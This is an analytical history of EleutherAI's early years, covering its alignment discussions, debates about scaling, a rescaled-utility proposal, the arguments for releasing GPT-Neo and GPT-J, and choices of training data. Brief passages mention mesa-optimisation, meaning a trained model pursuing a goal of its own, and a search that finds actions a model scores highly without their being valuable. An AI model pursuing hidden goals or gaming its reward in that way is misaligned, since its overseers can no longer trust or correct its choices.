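| Build an oracle | Let the system only answer questions, perhaps only scientific ones | Most likely to happen by default, and probably safe enough to start with | Get GPT-3 to give its best guess and not a typical internet user's |

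Gao gave most space to ways of extracting a model's concept of human values. Researchers might train the model briefly on a rough stand-in for those values and hope that it connected this to the richer concept it already had. Or they might locate the concept with interpretability tools, which show how a network computes its outputs. If the model had learned the concept too weakly, they could change the training data to make it easier to learn. Gao preferred these approaches to handwritten rules because human values are complicated and learned systems usually handle complexity better. But he conceded that nobody could guarantee the extracted concept would survive another system optimising for it.

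Charlie Steiner, the only commenter to discuss the proposals, asked whether anyone could safely use a language model inside a search for good actions without getting the equivalent of "deepDream's pictures of Maximum Dog". DeepDream is a Google program that alters a picture until an image recogniser responds to it as strongly as possible. The resulting picture is crowded with dog faces, but no person would call it a better dog. Similarly, a search for the action that a model rates as most valuable may find one that scores highly without being valuable. Gao didn't answer Steiner, but he had suggested in the post that people would probably use the extracted concept as one part of a larger reward system. That would reduce the danger without removing it.

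Most of the other comments were about Mary's Room, a thought experiment in which a scientist knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen red. A commenter called Dustin had been discussing it with his 11-year-old daughter, who thought Mary learns something when she first sees red because language is bad at conveying mental states. Gao, who had called language an extremely good medium for abstract concepts, replied that whatever words can't convey would make no difference to a model's predictions. Victor Levoso objected that Mary would notice the new experience and might remark on it, which a model would need to predict. Levoso was right, but a model can predict the remark without having the experience, so Gao's argument still holds. Two commenters then argued about physicalism. Only one comment discussed what to do about the poor odds the post gave humanity.

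### Doubts about scaling

The blogger nostalgebraist, who ran a Tumblr bot on EleutherAI's models, thought that people like Gao were too impressed by model size. Nostalgebraist had put up with Mesh TensorFlow to get the 2.7-billion-parameter model working, and moved the bot to GPT-J within a week. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (nost, 2021) dates from July 2021. Nostalgebraist gave up on finishing it and published it on 26 November, with notes on some claims that no longer seemed right.

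In the draft, nost breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four steps and names Gwern and "bmk", Gao's handle, among those who had made it:

1. More computation and data will keep lowering a model's prediction error.
2. The error may fall all the way to the unavoidable minimum.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have most human abilities, since it would have to be able to write an advanced mathematics textbook or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
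4. Each feasible increase in size makes models noticeably more intelligent.

Nost accepted every step except the fourth, arguing that the abilities that matter would arrive soon if they were one tenfold increase away, but never if they were a hundred such increases away.

People believed the fourth step because GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, but nost didn't think anyone had tested this properly. Researchers usually tested GPT-3 by giving it a prompt and reading the continuation. But GPT-3 learned to continue texts by all sorts of people, including ignorant ones, so it may produce a plausible mistake even when it could have answered correctly. Tests like these therefore underestimate every model. Larger models are also better at inferring the intended task from a prompt, which testers mistake for greater ability at the task itself. Nost's best example came from Janus, who had found that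 GPT-3 translated French badly without worked examples largely because it often didn't attempt a translation. The examples showed GPT-3 that it was supposed to translate, which it was already able to do.

Nost wanted tests that reward a system only for using the ability in question, like a maze with food at the end. For language models, this means training them further on the task. BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, had received such training, and the two did about equally well on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper. BERT-Large had usually seen more examples, so the result reflects less badly on GPT-3 than it seems to. Nost wrote in July that no one knew whether GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed or the 500-fold increase in size had improved performance very little. Nost withdrew this claim in the November notes because a paper from March 2021 had described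 a better way to test GPT models, though nost knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3.

Nost and Gao disagreed about when a model would learn to reason, though both argued from the same training objective. Gao expected a model to learn reasoning only after it had learned everything easier. Nost argued that training focuses on whatever a model is worst at, so every skill appears early in a poor form and improves slowly. For instance, OpenAI's researchers had reported that only models with around 3 billion parameters had learned the order of American presidents, but when Nost gave the smaller GPT-2 models a plain list to continue, the right name was often among their ten most likely predictions.

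The other evidence was nost's long experience of reading the bot, including a great many of its more than 80,000 posts. In one GPT-3 sample, a Wikipedia article about a Harry Potter film turned into a plot where Dumbledore dies and is later alive in hospital, and then into a cheerful film review. In nost's view, larger models went on for longer before they failed, but they failed just as badly, and future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". The November notes weakened this case as well. Early results in May from BIG-Bench, a large testing project, had shown sudden improvement at around 100 billion parameters on two of its four example tasks.

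In a reply below the draft, Janus called it the best post about language models in a long time but disagreed with its main conclusion. Even if a model improves smoothly at each word, it may improve abruptly at whole tasks. If a task takes 100 words and one bad word ruins it, a model that gets each word right 90 per cent of the time succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent of the time. Somebody who tracked only the accuracy per word would see steady improvement and miss the point at which the model became useful.

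Janus did agree that GPT-3's abilities were strangely uneven. It sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28 per cent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50 per cent with ten worked examples, and 76 per cent when the prompt looked like Python documentation. The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so the model plainly had the ability already, but how often it sorted correctly depended on the style of the prompt. Janus expected larger models to be less erratic.

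Nost hadn't thought of the argument about long tasks and asked why ordinary prose, which is also a long series of steps, improves so smoothly as models get larger. Nost answered that an odd word seldom ruins a paragraph and that even small models choose an acceptable word nearly every time. The jump appears only when one mistake ruins the task and the model's accuracy is passing through a narrow range. That might explain arithmetic, the one skill nost had seen appear suddenly in GPT-3.

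For anyone worried about danger, Janus had the better argument, because the danger depends on which tasks a system can finish. Nost was right that the tests of 2021 couldn't settle the disagreement. The prediction that larger models would never be smart in a way GPT-2 wasn't has held up poorly.

### Reading groups and infinite catgirls

Anyone who joined in 2020 could read #alignment-general, but organised teaching seems to have come later. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI describes reading groups as its most notable success in alignment education and places them in the second half of 2021 and the first three months of 2022. (The heading for the later period begins in "January 2021", almost certainly a slip for 2022, since the preceding section ends in December 2021.) The best known was the interpretability reading group, which looked for new papers on how neural networks work inside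 and invited their authors to present them. Another group, for newer members who didn't know the field, went through an adapted version of a course of alignment readings by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. EleutherAI doesn't give an exact starting date for either group.

When conversations about safety picked up in early 2022, members discussed not only interpretability but also mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a model which pursues a goal of its own. They also discussed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and infinite ethics, the question of how to choose between actions if the amount of good at stake might be infinite. Some members won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check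 the answer.

EleutherAI printed one contribution on this last subject in full, AI_WAIFU's proposal about catgirls.

An agent that wants to do as much good as possible can score a plan by its expected utility. It multiplies the good the plan would do in each possible world by that world's probability, then adds up the results. AI_WAIFU began with a known flaw in this method. Suppose a plan has a 1 in 2 chance of producing 2 units of good, a 1 in 4 chance of producing 4, a 1 in 8 chance of producing 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the total, so the total is infinite. A plan that does half as much good in every world also has an infinite total, so this method gives the agent no reason to prefer the better plan.

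The usual fix is to cap utility. But an agent whose utility levels off at around 1,000 units is nearly indifferent between getting 100,000 and 400,000, and a difference of one or two units barely matters to it either. AI_WAIFU complained that such agents "go insane or become apathetic" when the amount of good they can achieve is far larger or smaller than the range they are sensitive to.

The proposal was to give every possible world its own scale. The agent finds the worst and the best results that any policy (a complete plan of action) could reach in that world, and calls them 0 and 1. It places every other result between them and only then averages across worlds:

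$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{M} P(M)\,\frac{g(M,\pi) - g_{\min}(M)}{g_{\max}(M) - g_{\min}(M)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $M$ a possible world, $P(M)$ its probability and $g(M,\pi)$ the good that the policy achieves there.

An agent could be in either of two equally likely worlds. In world A it can achieve between 0 and 10 units of good, and in world B between 0 and 1,000,000. It has to choose between policies P and Q.

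| | Good in A | Good in B | Rescaled in A | Rescaled in B | Rescaled score | Ordinary expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 8 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 50,004 |
| Policy Q | 2 | 400,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 200,001 |

Under the ordinary method, world B determines the result and Q wins easily. After rescaling, P wins because it does very well by A's standards and only somewhat worse than Q by B's.

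Rescaling solves the original problem because every score lies between 0 and 1, so the sum can't grow without limit and nobody has to pick a ceiling in advance. An agent that doesn't know whether its world is small or enormous will try to do well in both cases.

The drawback is that the agent's choices no longer depend on how much good there is, only on how well it does compared with the best it could have done. In the example, one more unit in A counts as much as 100,000 more in B, a trade few people would accept if the units were lives.

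The ranking also depends on options the agent doesn't take. Suppose it discovers a third policy that would achieve 100 units in A and nothing in B. The top of A's scale moves from 10 to 100, so P's score drops to 0.09 and Q's to 0.21. Q now ranks above P, although neither policy has changed. The new policy ranks above both with a score of 0.50, but choosing it gives up all the good in B. In a world where every policy leads to the same result, the formula divides by zero and needs a special rule.

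Infinite worlds, which the proposal was meant to handle, are harder still. AI_WAIFU wanted the agent to pursue infinitely many catgirls where possible and finitely many otherwise, but didn't explain in the message how to score a finite number on a scale whose top is infinite. If every finite number counts as zero, an agent that can't be sure of reaching infinity has no reason to prefer a million catgirls to one. AI_WAIFU had introduced the proposal as "a galaxy-brain idea" and admitted to not having proved that it worked.

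## What was the case for releasing GPT-Neo and GPT-J?

EleutherAI gave its reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, a blog post of about a page. The post is about the GPT-3-sized model the group still hoped to train. It doesn't mention GPT-Neo or GPT-J, but most of its reasoning applies to them too. EleutherAI wrote that its members had discussed the risks extensively and were "by now quite certain" that releasing such a model would be good for society on balance. Anyone who disagreed could argue in #alignment-general.

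| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Some safety research needs the model itself. The first truly dangerous AI may be a larger version of the same design. Models of GPT-3's size have not caused a catastrophe. | Researchers should get such models now, while the models are still fairly harmless. |
| The GPT-3 paper did more than 99 per cent of the damage by showing how simple the model was. Anyone with enough money can copy it. The worst 1 per cent of dangerous actors do more than 99 per cent of the harm. | Withholding a copy won't keep the technology from the people who matter most. |
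| Propaganda doesn't depend on language models, and secrecy doesn't repair the weaknesses that propaganda exploits. | People should study the attacks and develop defences. |

The post has no date. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021), a July news report, attributes the post to Leahy and describes it as a response to worries about misuse. The post lists HyperCLOVA, which the Korean company Naver made public in May 2021, and Wudao 2.0, a Chinese model announced around the start of June. Unless somebody added these names later, the post went up within weeks of GPT-J's release. It probably went up just before, since it doesn't list GPT-J, but this is weak evidence because it also leaves out GPT-Neo, which had been out for more than two months.

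The June post came too late to have persuaded anyone to release GPT-Neo. By January the group had also promised CoreWeave that it would publish the weights of its big model, so in June it was defending a commitment it had already made. But Leahy had given some of the same reasons in January 2021, when he told VentureBeat that models like GPT-3 were becoming a commodity whether or not EleutherAI released one. He thought the most his group could do was give people with few resources, especially academics, a chance to study such models outside the companies' labs.

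In January, perhaps because a journalist was choosing the questions, he also discussed prejudice in models and the energy used to train them. The June post mentions neither and focuses on the dangers of propaganda and much more powerful future models. He expected academics to investigate how models reproduce prejudice. The group had left some datasets out of the Pile because it found them unacceptably biased, but he disliked censorship as a general solution and wanted systems that could "learn all that can be learned about evil" and use it to fight evil. He called the energy used in training a "red herring" and claimed, without giving figures, that it was much less than that of a single transatlantic flight.

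### Did safety researchers need the weights?

The claim is most convincing for interpretability. A researcher who wants to know how a model produces a word has to look at the numbers each layer computes, change some of them and see how the output changes. OpenAI's API did not let researchers do this with GPT-3.

EleutherAI also took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI, a system powerful enough to remake the economy, would involve no radically new idea. It would be a scaled-up transformer, the same kind of neural network as GPT-3 and EleutherAI's own models. If so, what researchers learned from a model in 2021 might still be useful when the stakes were much higher.

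Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study finished in December 2022, examined how models like GPT-3 reached other developers and the public. Cottier noted that people still wanted direct access to weights even though they could use and retrain GPT-3 through the API. He thought hosted models were good enough for much of the research on how models behave, but not for some interpretability work. This supports EleutherAI's premise, but for a narrower set of experiments than "safety research" suggests.

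EleutherAI's post didn't discuss the compromise of giving the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Meta did this in May 2022 with OPT-175B, its own GPT-3-sized model, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could get the weights this way. The same policy at EleutherAI would have kept out most propagandists. As Cottier understood Meta's application form, it would also have kept out anyone without a relevant publication, which probably describes most of the people who joined EleutherAI's server in 2020.

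The premise about catastrophe came with a joke that GPT-3 existed and "we have not yet been taken over by some form of malicious AGI". That is decent evidence about takeover but much weaker evidence about fraud or propaganda, because OpenAI was policing its customers and nobody can police the use of a downloaded copy.

The premise about scale fits the models EleutherAI released rather badly. The group wrote that some abilities worth studying appear only in larger models, such as GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. That is a good reason to publish a copy of GPT-3, but EleutherAI's models were much closer in size to GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published and which had 1.5 billion parameters. The larger GPT-Neo had less than twice as many, and GPT-J had four times as many. GPT-3 had 29 times as many as GPT-J and 65 times as many as GPT-Neo. Being smaller made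 EleutherAI's models safer to release but also less useful for studying the effects of scale.

### The model they would not release

EleutherAI made one exception. It would not release "a truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with one quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3), because nobody could know what such a system might be able to do.

EleutherAI was willing to release a copy of GPT-3 because the original had already been running for a year without disaster. A group that follows this rule stays behind the most advanced developers and releases only what others have, in effect, already tested. In an interview after he founded Conjecture, Leahy said that this had always been the policy, and that the group thought particular models should be open for particular reasons but had never held that everything should be.

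As a limit, however, a quadrillion parameters is far too high, almost four tenfold increases above GPT-3. In the same month, Gao published his estimate that a model might learn to reason dangerously well after only a few tenfold increases. If he was right, a group that waited for a quadrillion parameters before becoming cautious could already have released a dangerous model. EleutherAI presumably didn't mean the number as a threshold, but it gave no other. It didn't say in the post what it would have done with a model ten or a hundred times larger than GPT-3, and it never had to decide.

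### "Name three experiments"

In the same interview, Leahy recalled that people in alignment had objected to the project, asking why he had to build new models when he could use GPT-2. He answered that he wanted to see the properties of bigger models. They said those properties probably existed in the smaller models too, and challenged him to name three experiments he would do with this exact model.

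Leahy said he could have come up with three, but that this was "missing the point". He wanted people to stare at the models really hard. He said that most of what he knew, and most of his advantage over other researchers, came from the time he spent building them. He compared the papers to a machine's handbook, which can teach a lot, but said that running the machine teaches other things.

I'd expect most experimental scientists to sympathise with this.

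Leahy's reply defends building large models, not releasing them. He learned what he knew by training them, and would have learned it even if the group had never released the weights. Somebody who downloads GPT-J can study it closely, but doesn't learn how to train it. The request for three experiments was also a fair way to find out whether GPT-2 would be enough, though people often can't say what they will find in something new before they have looked at it. By early 2022 EleutherAI had answered the request with a list of research directions in its paper on GPT-NeoX-20B.

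### Had the damage already been done?

EleutherAI claimed that "most (>99%)" of the damage from GPT-3 happened the moment OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. "The only secret was that it was possible," the group wrote, borrowing an old remark about the atomic bomb. It didn't explain the figure, and there is no sign that anyone measured the damage, so ">99%" seems to mean "nearly all".

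Whether the GPT-3 paper did nearly all the damage depends on the kind of damage. If the worry is a race between companies, the paper probably did do most of it. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. These companies already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the knowledge of how well scaling worked. But even this damage can't be dated to "the moment" the paper came out. By Cottier's account, OpenAI deliberately made the paper boring, and hardly anyone searched for GPT-3 for about six weeks. Interest rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with access to the API began showing on Twitter what the model could do.

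The GPT-3 paper did very little to enable misuse, because spammers can't do anything with a description of a model that costs millions of dollars to train. They need the model's weights or an account with OpenAI.

The percentage is also the wrong measure, because whoever decides about a release can't undo the earlier damage and has to compare the harm the release would add with the good it would do. That added harm may be large even if it is only one per cent of an enormous total.

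EleutherAI went on to argue that nobody could contain the technology, since "just about anyone" could build such a model if a bunch of volunteers with donated computing could. But the volunteers hadn't built one. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for training as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show that GPT-J had trained on 400 billion tokens, which gives about 1.4 × 10²² operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about 3.2 × 10²³, or 22 times as much. By Cottier's estimate GPT-NeoX-20B used about 9.3 × 10²², still less than a third of GPT-3's total.

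The donated chips weren't available to just anyone, either. EleutherAI had calculated that training a model of GPT-3's size would take more than two years even with Google's generous supply of TPUs, which is why CoreWeave's offer mattered so much. Cottier put the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million. By May 2022 better chips had brought this down to about $1.7 million for Meta, or $6 million with all the trial runs, but he thought a few good hobbyists would still need around $10 million. Leahy himself had told VentureBeat in January that the largest models would be "out of reach for smaller actors" and that he saw no way around this.

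The dates in Cottier's study show who could copy GPT-3 and who couldn't.

| Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Model | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 7 | Gopher (DeepMind), better than GPT-3 | Nobody outside DeepMind, which announced it a year later |
| March 2021 | 10 | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | Anyone |
| May 2021 | 12 | HyperCLOVA (Naver) | Nobody outside Naver |
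| June 2021 | 12 | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Anyone |
| February 2022 | 20 | GPT-NeoX-20B | Anyone |
| May 2022 | 23 | OPT-175B (Meta) | Researchers who applied |

EleutherAI had cited OpenAI's estimate that its lead over imitators was six months at best. That was almost exactly right for DeepMind but much too short for everyone else. Rethink Priorities reports with 85 per cent confidence that no independent group, university or very small company built a model like GPT-3 on its own in the first two years. Sid Black told Cottier there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that his team had the skill to build one and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this overconfident but didn't dismiss it.

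The examples in the post are also weak evidence. EleutherAI named six models to show that well-funded groups were acquiring GPT-3's capabilities. Two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM (8 billion parameters) and Microsoft's Turing-NLG (17 billion), came out before the GPT-3 paper. PanGu-α, from China, had 200 billion parameters but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens of text, far too few for its size. HyperCLOVA did support the claim, and Cottier counts it as the first model like GPT-3 that anybody else made public.

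So EleutherAI was right that rich companies would catch up, but wrong that anyone could. Its premise about the worst 1 per cent of actors was supposed to address this problem. If nearly all the harm comes from a few very dangerous actors who can train their own models, a public release adds little harm. That argument works for a government with its own AI programme, but not for a gang of swindlers, who may be very dangerous without being able to train anything.

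### What did publication speed up?

A better defence of the releases than EleutherAI's own comes mostly from Cottier. He was 90 per cent confident that training code published a year or more after the best private models would speed up the leading developers' later releases by no more than a month. Those developers had their own code and, by then, better models. Cottier generally favoured leading labs publishing less, so he had no obvious reason to play down the effect of open releases.

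Groups further behind, including EleutherAI, benefited more. Cottier estimated that the lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months, and the lack of a ready dataset by about four weeks. But the group saved time by copying its training settings from the GPT-3 paper, which Cottier estimates at two weeks in one place and a month in another. He calls the general process a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool, dataset or small model makes the next large model easier to build, even when the best models stay private.

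By this reasoning, releasing the Pile needed justifying at least as much as releasing the models did. Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, and Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week. He advised developers not to publish large new datasets. EleutherAI had published the Pile at the beginning of the year, but EleutherAI's post discusses only the release of a model.

Cottier acknowledges that his estimates are uncertain. He consulted about 30 experts, but many of the estimates rest on intuition and a small set of case studies, and the ranges often span a factor of ten. His estimates are still better evidence than the 99 per cent figure, because he shows how he reached them.

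### "Photoshop for text"

Finally, EleutherAI argued that language models were only the latest propaganda tool for attacking a society's ability to work out what is true. It called it "security theatre" for companies to put a model behind a commercial API at almost no cost and claim credit for safety while troll farms and social media algorithms did more damage. The group compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned even though people could fake pictures with it.

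The Gradient had already questioned the Photoshop comparison in 2019, in its case against releasing GPT-2. A person has to make each Photoshop fake, whereas a language model can keep writing unattended. In January Leahy had told VentureBeat that an extremist would find it much cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm. Cottier's figures suggest that this stopped being true, at least for volume of text. He estimated that in 2022 it would cost $240 to run BLOOM, an open model about as large as GPT-3, for 24 hours and generate 150 million English words. At 1,000 words an hour, a troll farm would need 75 people working full time for a year to write that much. The operator would first need a very good computer science graduate for about three months to set up the model, and a large volume of text isn't necessarily persuasive, but the difference in price is huge.

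GPT-J was far less demanding to run than BLOOM. InfoQ reported that Aran Komatsuzaki, who worked on GPT-J with Ben Wang, said it would run on any hardware with a little more than 12 gigabytes of memory. This made it useful to anyone with one good graphics card, whether a student or a propagandist.

Still, Cottier's figures don't show that the API was much of a barrier. He put the price of the same 150 million words from OpenAI at about $4,000, with almost no technical skill required. Withholding the weights gave OpenAI the chance to notice such a customer and close the account. EleutherAI called this kind of protection security through obscurity. The usual complaint about obscurity is that it hides a flaw from the people who could fix it, but here the flaw was the public's susceptibility to fake text, which nobody can patch. EleutherAI hoped that research would produce countermeasures but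 didn't say what they might be, and Leahy had argued in 2019 that software for spotting fake text wouldn't solve the problem.

Leahy cared less about this debate than the post suggests. On The Jim Rutt Show, soon after GPT-J came out, he accepted that people could misuse such systems but didn't consider it the biggest threat. He thought AI was advancing so quickly that by the time bad actors had learned to use one generation of models at scale, much more powerful ones would exist. That view gives little reason to worry about spam from GPT-J, but good reason to worry about anything that speeds up AI progress. The post's only argument about speeding up progress is the claim that the damage was already done.

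### The short version

In early 2022, a commenter writing on EleutherAI's behalf summarized the case on LessWrong. The commenter argued that EleutherAI's models were far behind the best ones, so releasing them contributed very little to dangerous capabilities. There was also a significant chance that any worthwhile alignment research would require access to large language models. The best outcome would be a new alignment technique, found with EleutherAI's models, that still worked on superhuman systems.

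This is a much better argument than the blog post's. It holds if the added risk is small and the possible benefit is large, even without the 99 per cent figure or the claim that anyone can build a GPT-3. Cottier's estimates support the part about risk. The person who had raised the issue thanked the commenter but replied that access could also benefit researchers who don't care about alignment.

The two parts are in some tension, since the models have to be too weak to help people build dangerous AI but similar enough to dangerous AI to teach something about it. The best answer is probably that the leading companies already had better models, so a release gave them almost nothing and gave outsiders a great deal. That favored safety research if outsiders were more likely than company researchers to work on it.

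Biderman gave more weight to other reasons when she later explained the releases in a statement to the US Senate. She wrote that the founders felt keeping GPT-3 private had "stifled innovation" and research on the capabilities, failures and biases of such models. Many people on LessWrong would have welcomed slower innovation. Her statement, the blog post and the January interview all express a wish to let people outside a few companies study the models.

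### Had Leahy changed his mind since 2019?

In 2019 Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private to support a custom of respecting developers' caution, even when it proved unnecessary. Two years later his group was trying to copy and publish GPT-3, which OpenAI was also withholding.

By the time of the blog post, OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 after all and had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company. Leahy had believed in 2019 that OpenAI's caution was sincere, but EleutherAI was now describing commercial APIs as theatre. Withholding GPT-J would also have been a greater loss to researchers than withholding Leahy's copy of GPT-2, which was so poor that nobody lost much when he didn't release it.

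The custom of withholding models like GPT-3 was stronger than EleutherAI's post implied. Cottier found nine such models built before OPT-175B, none with widely available weights. DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for about nine months longer than necessary, partly out of concern about harm, though EleutherAI couldn't have known that in June 2021. Publicly releasing a copy of GPT-3 would have gone against the practice of nearly every other developer of such models.

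GPT-Neo and GPT-J didn't go that far. Google had published the weights of T5, with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. Facebook's Megatron-11B was also available. (This makes it hard to accept Biderman's claim to the Senate that three of EleutherAI's models were each the world's largest open language model when they came out.) GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was well below the size of models that large companies had already released, so Leahy could have supported its release without abandoning his 2019 position.

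He would have had more trouble with the full-sized model, which the post was written to defend. The custom was supposed to be in place before anyone built a dangerous model, but EleutherAI's exception for an unprecedentedly large one delays caution until the model is already frightening. The group may have had an answer to this, but the post doesn't give one. On LessWrong, a commenter who defended Leahy's change of heart over GPT-2 conceded that starting another project to open-source GPT-3 a year later didn't look like the act of someone determined to avoid advancing capabilities above all else.

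## What did members disagree about, and what did they hold back?

EleutherAI's blog post explains why releasing a model would be good, but not who decided to release one, or when. In the server's first week, before they had a model, members seem to have decided that they would release one, and there is little sign that they debated it again. They argued more about the text that went into the Pile. According to Leahy, they also kept at least two discoveries to themselves.

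### Who decided to release the models?

On 13 July 2020 a student offered the group time on his university's computing cluster, as long as the work was legal, acceptable and public. When he asked whether they would release the model, Gao said yes and described the group as "openai but like actually open". Sid Black then gave a more careful answer and directed the student to #alignment-general. A copy of the early chat logs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes the conversation.

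By January 2021, EleutherAI officially planned to publish its models' weights. When Biderman announced the agreement with CoreWeave, she wrote that the group had already intended to do so, and that CoreWeave was keen on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". So the company didn't push EleutherAI into a release, though the agreement made it harder to back out. In an early list of questions and answers, written before the models had names, EleutherAI had promised only to open-source its training code.

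The group then trained the two GPT-Neo models and, as EleutherAI put it in the first retrospective, "promptly forgot about them". The code had so many problems that members were busier working out how to deal with them than publishing the models. When Black announced the weights, he wrote that the group would now mostly archive the code. Nothing in the group's account suggests that caution played any part in the months of delay, though from outside it could look like a cautious staged release, like OpenAI's with GPT-2.

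Anyone on the server could use early Neo models in a channel called #the-faraday-cage, mostly to laugh at how bad they were. The name seems to come from one of the members' GPT-3 horror stories, in which the safest place for the group's own AI was a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals) on a network with no outside connection.

The retrospective doesn't name anyone who decided to release GPT-J. Ben Wang announced the model to the whole server, with links to the code, a notebook for running it and a public demonstration. Leahy is documented as defending the release against concerns about misuse, but InfoQ didn't report who had raised them.

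Probably nobody thought there was much left to decide. The group existed to publish models like this one, and it had published two in March to general delight. In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong defended Leahy by arguing that he had little choice once the project was "already somewhat on the rails". He could hardly delete the server, the commenter said, or tell people who had worked for months that they wouldn't be publishing after all. Another commenter, Ofer, replied that this was a good description of how people come to create catastrophic risks.

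Ofer was right that this is a weak defence. If a group can't stop once its volunteers have done the work, it has to consider the dangers before they start. In 2019, Leahy had publicly promised to release his GPT-2 and changed his mind within a week, but he was working alone then and disappointed hardly anyone.

The group handled GPT-NeoX-20B a little more formally. When EleutherAI announced the model, a week before releasing the weights, it pointed members to the #release-discussion channel. But the announcement already gave the release date, and people could try the model on goose.ai in the meantime.

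### Did anyone object?

The chat logs on Hugging Face cover one general channel from about 7 to 14 July 2020. Nobody in them objects to releasing a model, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because there was no model yet and the logs don't include #alignment-general. They also don't cover the spring of 2021, when there was a model to release. The first retrospective doesn't mention any objections from that spring, but it was a birthday post, so there was little reason to include them.

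In the logs from around 12 July, Black, one of the founders, said the "danger-hype" over GPT-2 had benefited OpenAI. He thought OpenAI had been right to consider the dangers but, in hindsight, had clearly overestimated them. His view was milder than the complaint about "security theatre" in the blog post a year later.

The next day, a newcomer suggested that the group might be able to take a shortcut by extracting GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. Researchers had described ways to reconstruct a model by sending it many questions and learning from its answers. Leahy doubted that this would work on such a large model, and said he wouldn't do it even if it did, because it would be "a dick move". He was happy to rebuild OpenAI's model from its published paper, but he objected to taking it through the company's own service, more out of manners than concern for safety.

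The only dispute about secrecy that week was over whether to publicize the group itself. The server was about five days old, Presser had tweeted about the project, and strangers were turning up. Gao said he thought they hadn't wanted it on Twitter. Presser found the message he had relied on, which said the group was "not secret, just project focused", and admitted that he had missed the part about Twitter. Black saw no harm in the tweet, since they were going to open-source the work anyway, and Gao was soon pleased that it had brought in Gwern.

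That week Gao also wrote "open source everything" and, a moment later, "open model everything". In between, Leahy described the group as hackers having fun, and then he wrote "Yup". In 2022 he insisted that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything. The 2020 messages don't strictly contradict him, because they were slogans typed between jokes rather than a policy, and it isn't clear which message he was agreeing with. But people who joined that week had good reason to think the group intended full openness, which is relevant to Leahy's later complaint that outsiders kept misunderstanding its position.

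### What belonged in the Pile?

Members disagreed more openly about data. On the evening of 7 July 2020, Black looked at some logs from IRC, an older chat network, and warned that the group might have to think seriously about bias. Leahy agreed it was a real problem, then mentioned that full archives of 4chan were also available.

"Oh god no," Black replied. Leahy jokingly suggested that they train a small model only on 4chan and release it there to see if anyone noticed. Black quickly came round to the idea and also asked for the archives of 8chan, an even more extreme message board. Gao wrote "how about no". He said that he could accept fairly toxic data, but that 4chan was the definition of toxicity on the internet. They agreed to keep both boards out of the main models, and Leahy said he might still play with the 4chan data privately.

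A later dispute was about Literotica, a website for erotic stories. In 2021 Alan D. Thompson, who writes about AI models, copied one participant's account from the forum Hacker News to his own website without naming the participant, who was almost certainly Presser. The participant had argued hard for including the stories and thought it was "totally lame" when the group dropped them. He was just as dismissive when he learned that the group had also rejected the US Congressional Record, the written record of debates in Congress, though he admitted he hadn't known what it was. After another member privately explained the reasons, he decided within a few minutes that the Record would have been "a Very Bad Idea" in a model's default training data, and that the group "had just been trying to do good work this whole time".

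Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, gave the official reasons. The Pile has 22 parts, and the paper also lists material that the group considered and rejected. The Congressional Record goes back to about 1800, and the group found a great deal of extremely racist text in it. It had already collected and processed the Literotica stories before it dropped them, for three reasons:

- It had decided against fan fiction because other text was easier to get. That would have left erotica as the Pile's only short fiction, which might have skewed the models.
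- The stories needed more checking than the group had given its other sources.
- They contained a lot of stereotypes, including racial ones.

The two accounts agree on what happened, but Presser changed his mind only about the Congressional Record. He doesn't say that he ever accepted the decision about Literotica. He also remembered the Record as between 1 and 15 gigabytes, and thought this would have been a significant share of the Pile. Even 15 gigabytes is less than 2 per cent of the Pile's 825 GiB, so the group gave up very little by leaving the Record out.

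The stories were still easy to get after the group dropped them. Presser's account links to the group's own copy, which remained on The Eye, the archive that hosted the Pile. Leahy cheerfully described The Eye to the Open Source Initiative as a "pirate data hosting service". Anyone who wanted an erotic model could download the file and train one. Leaving the stories out only affected models trained on the Pile without added data.

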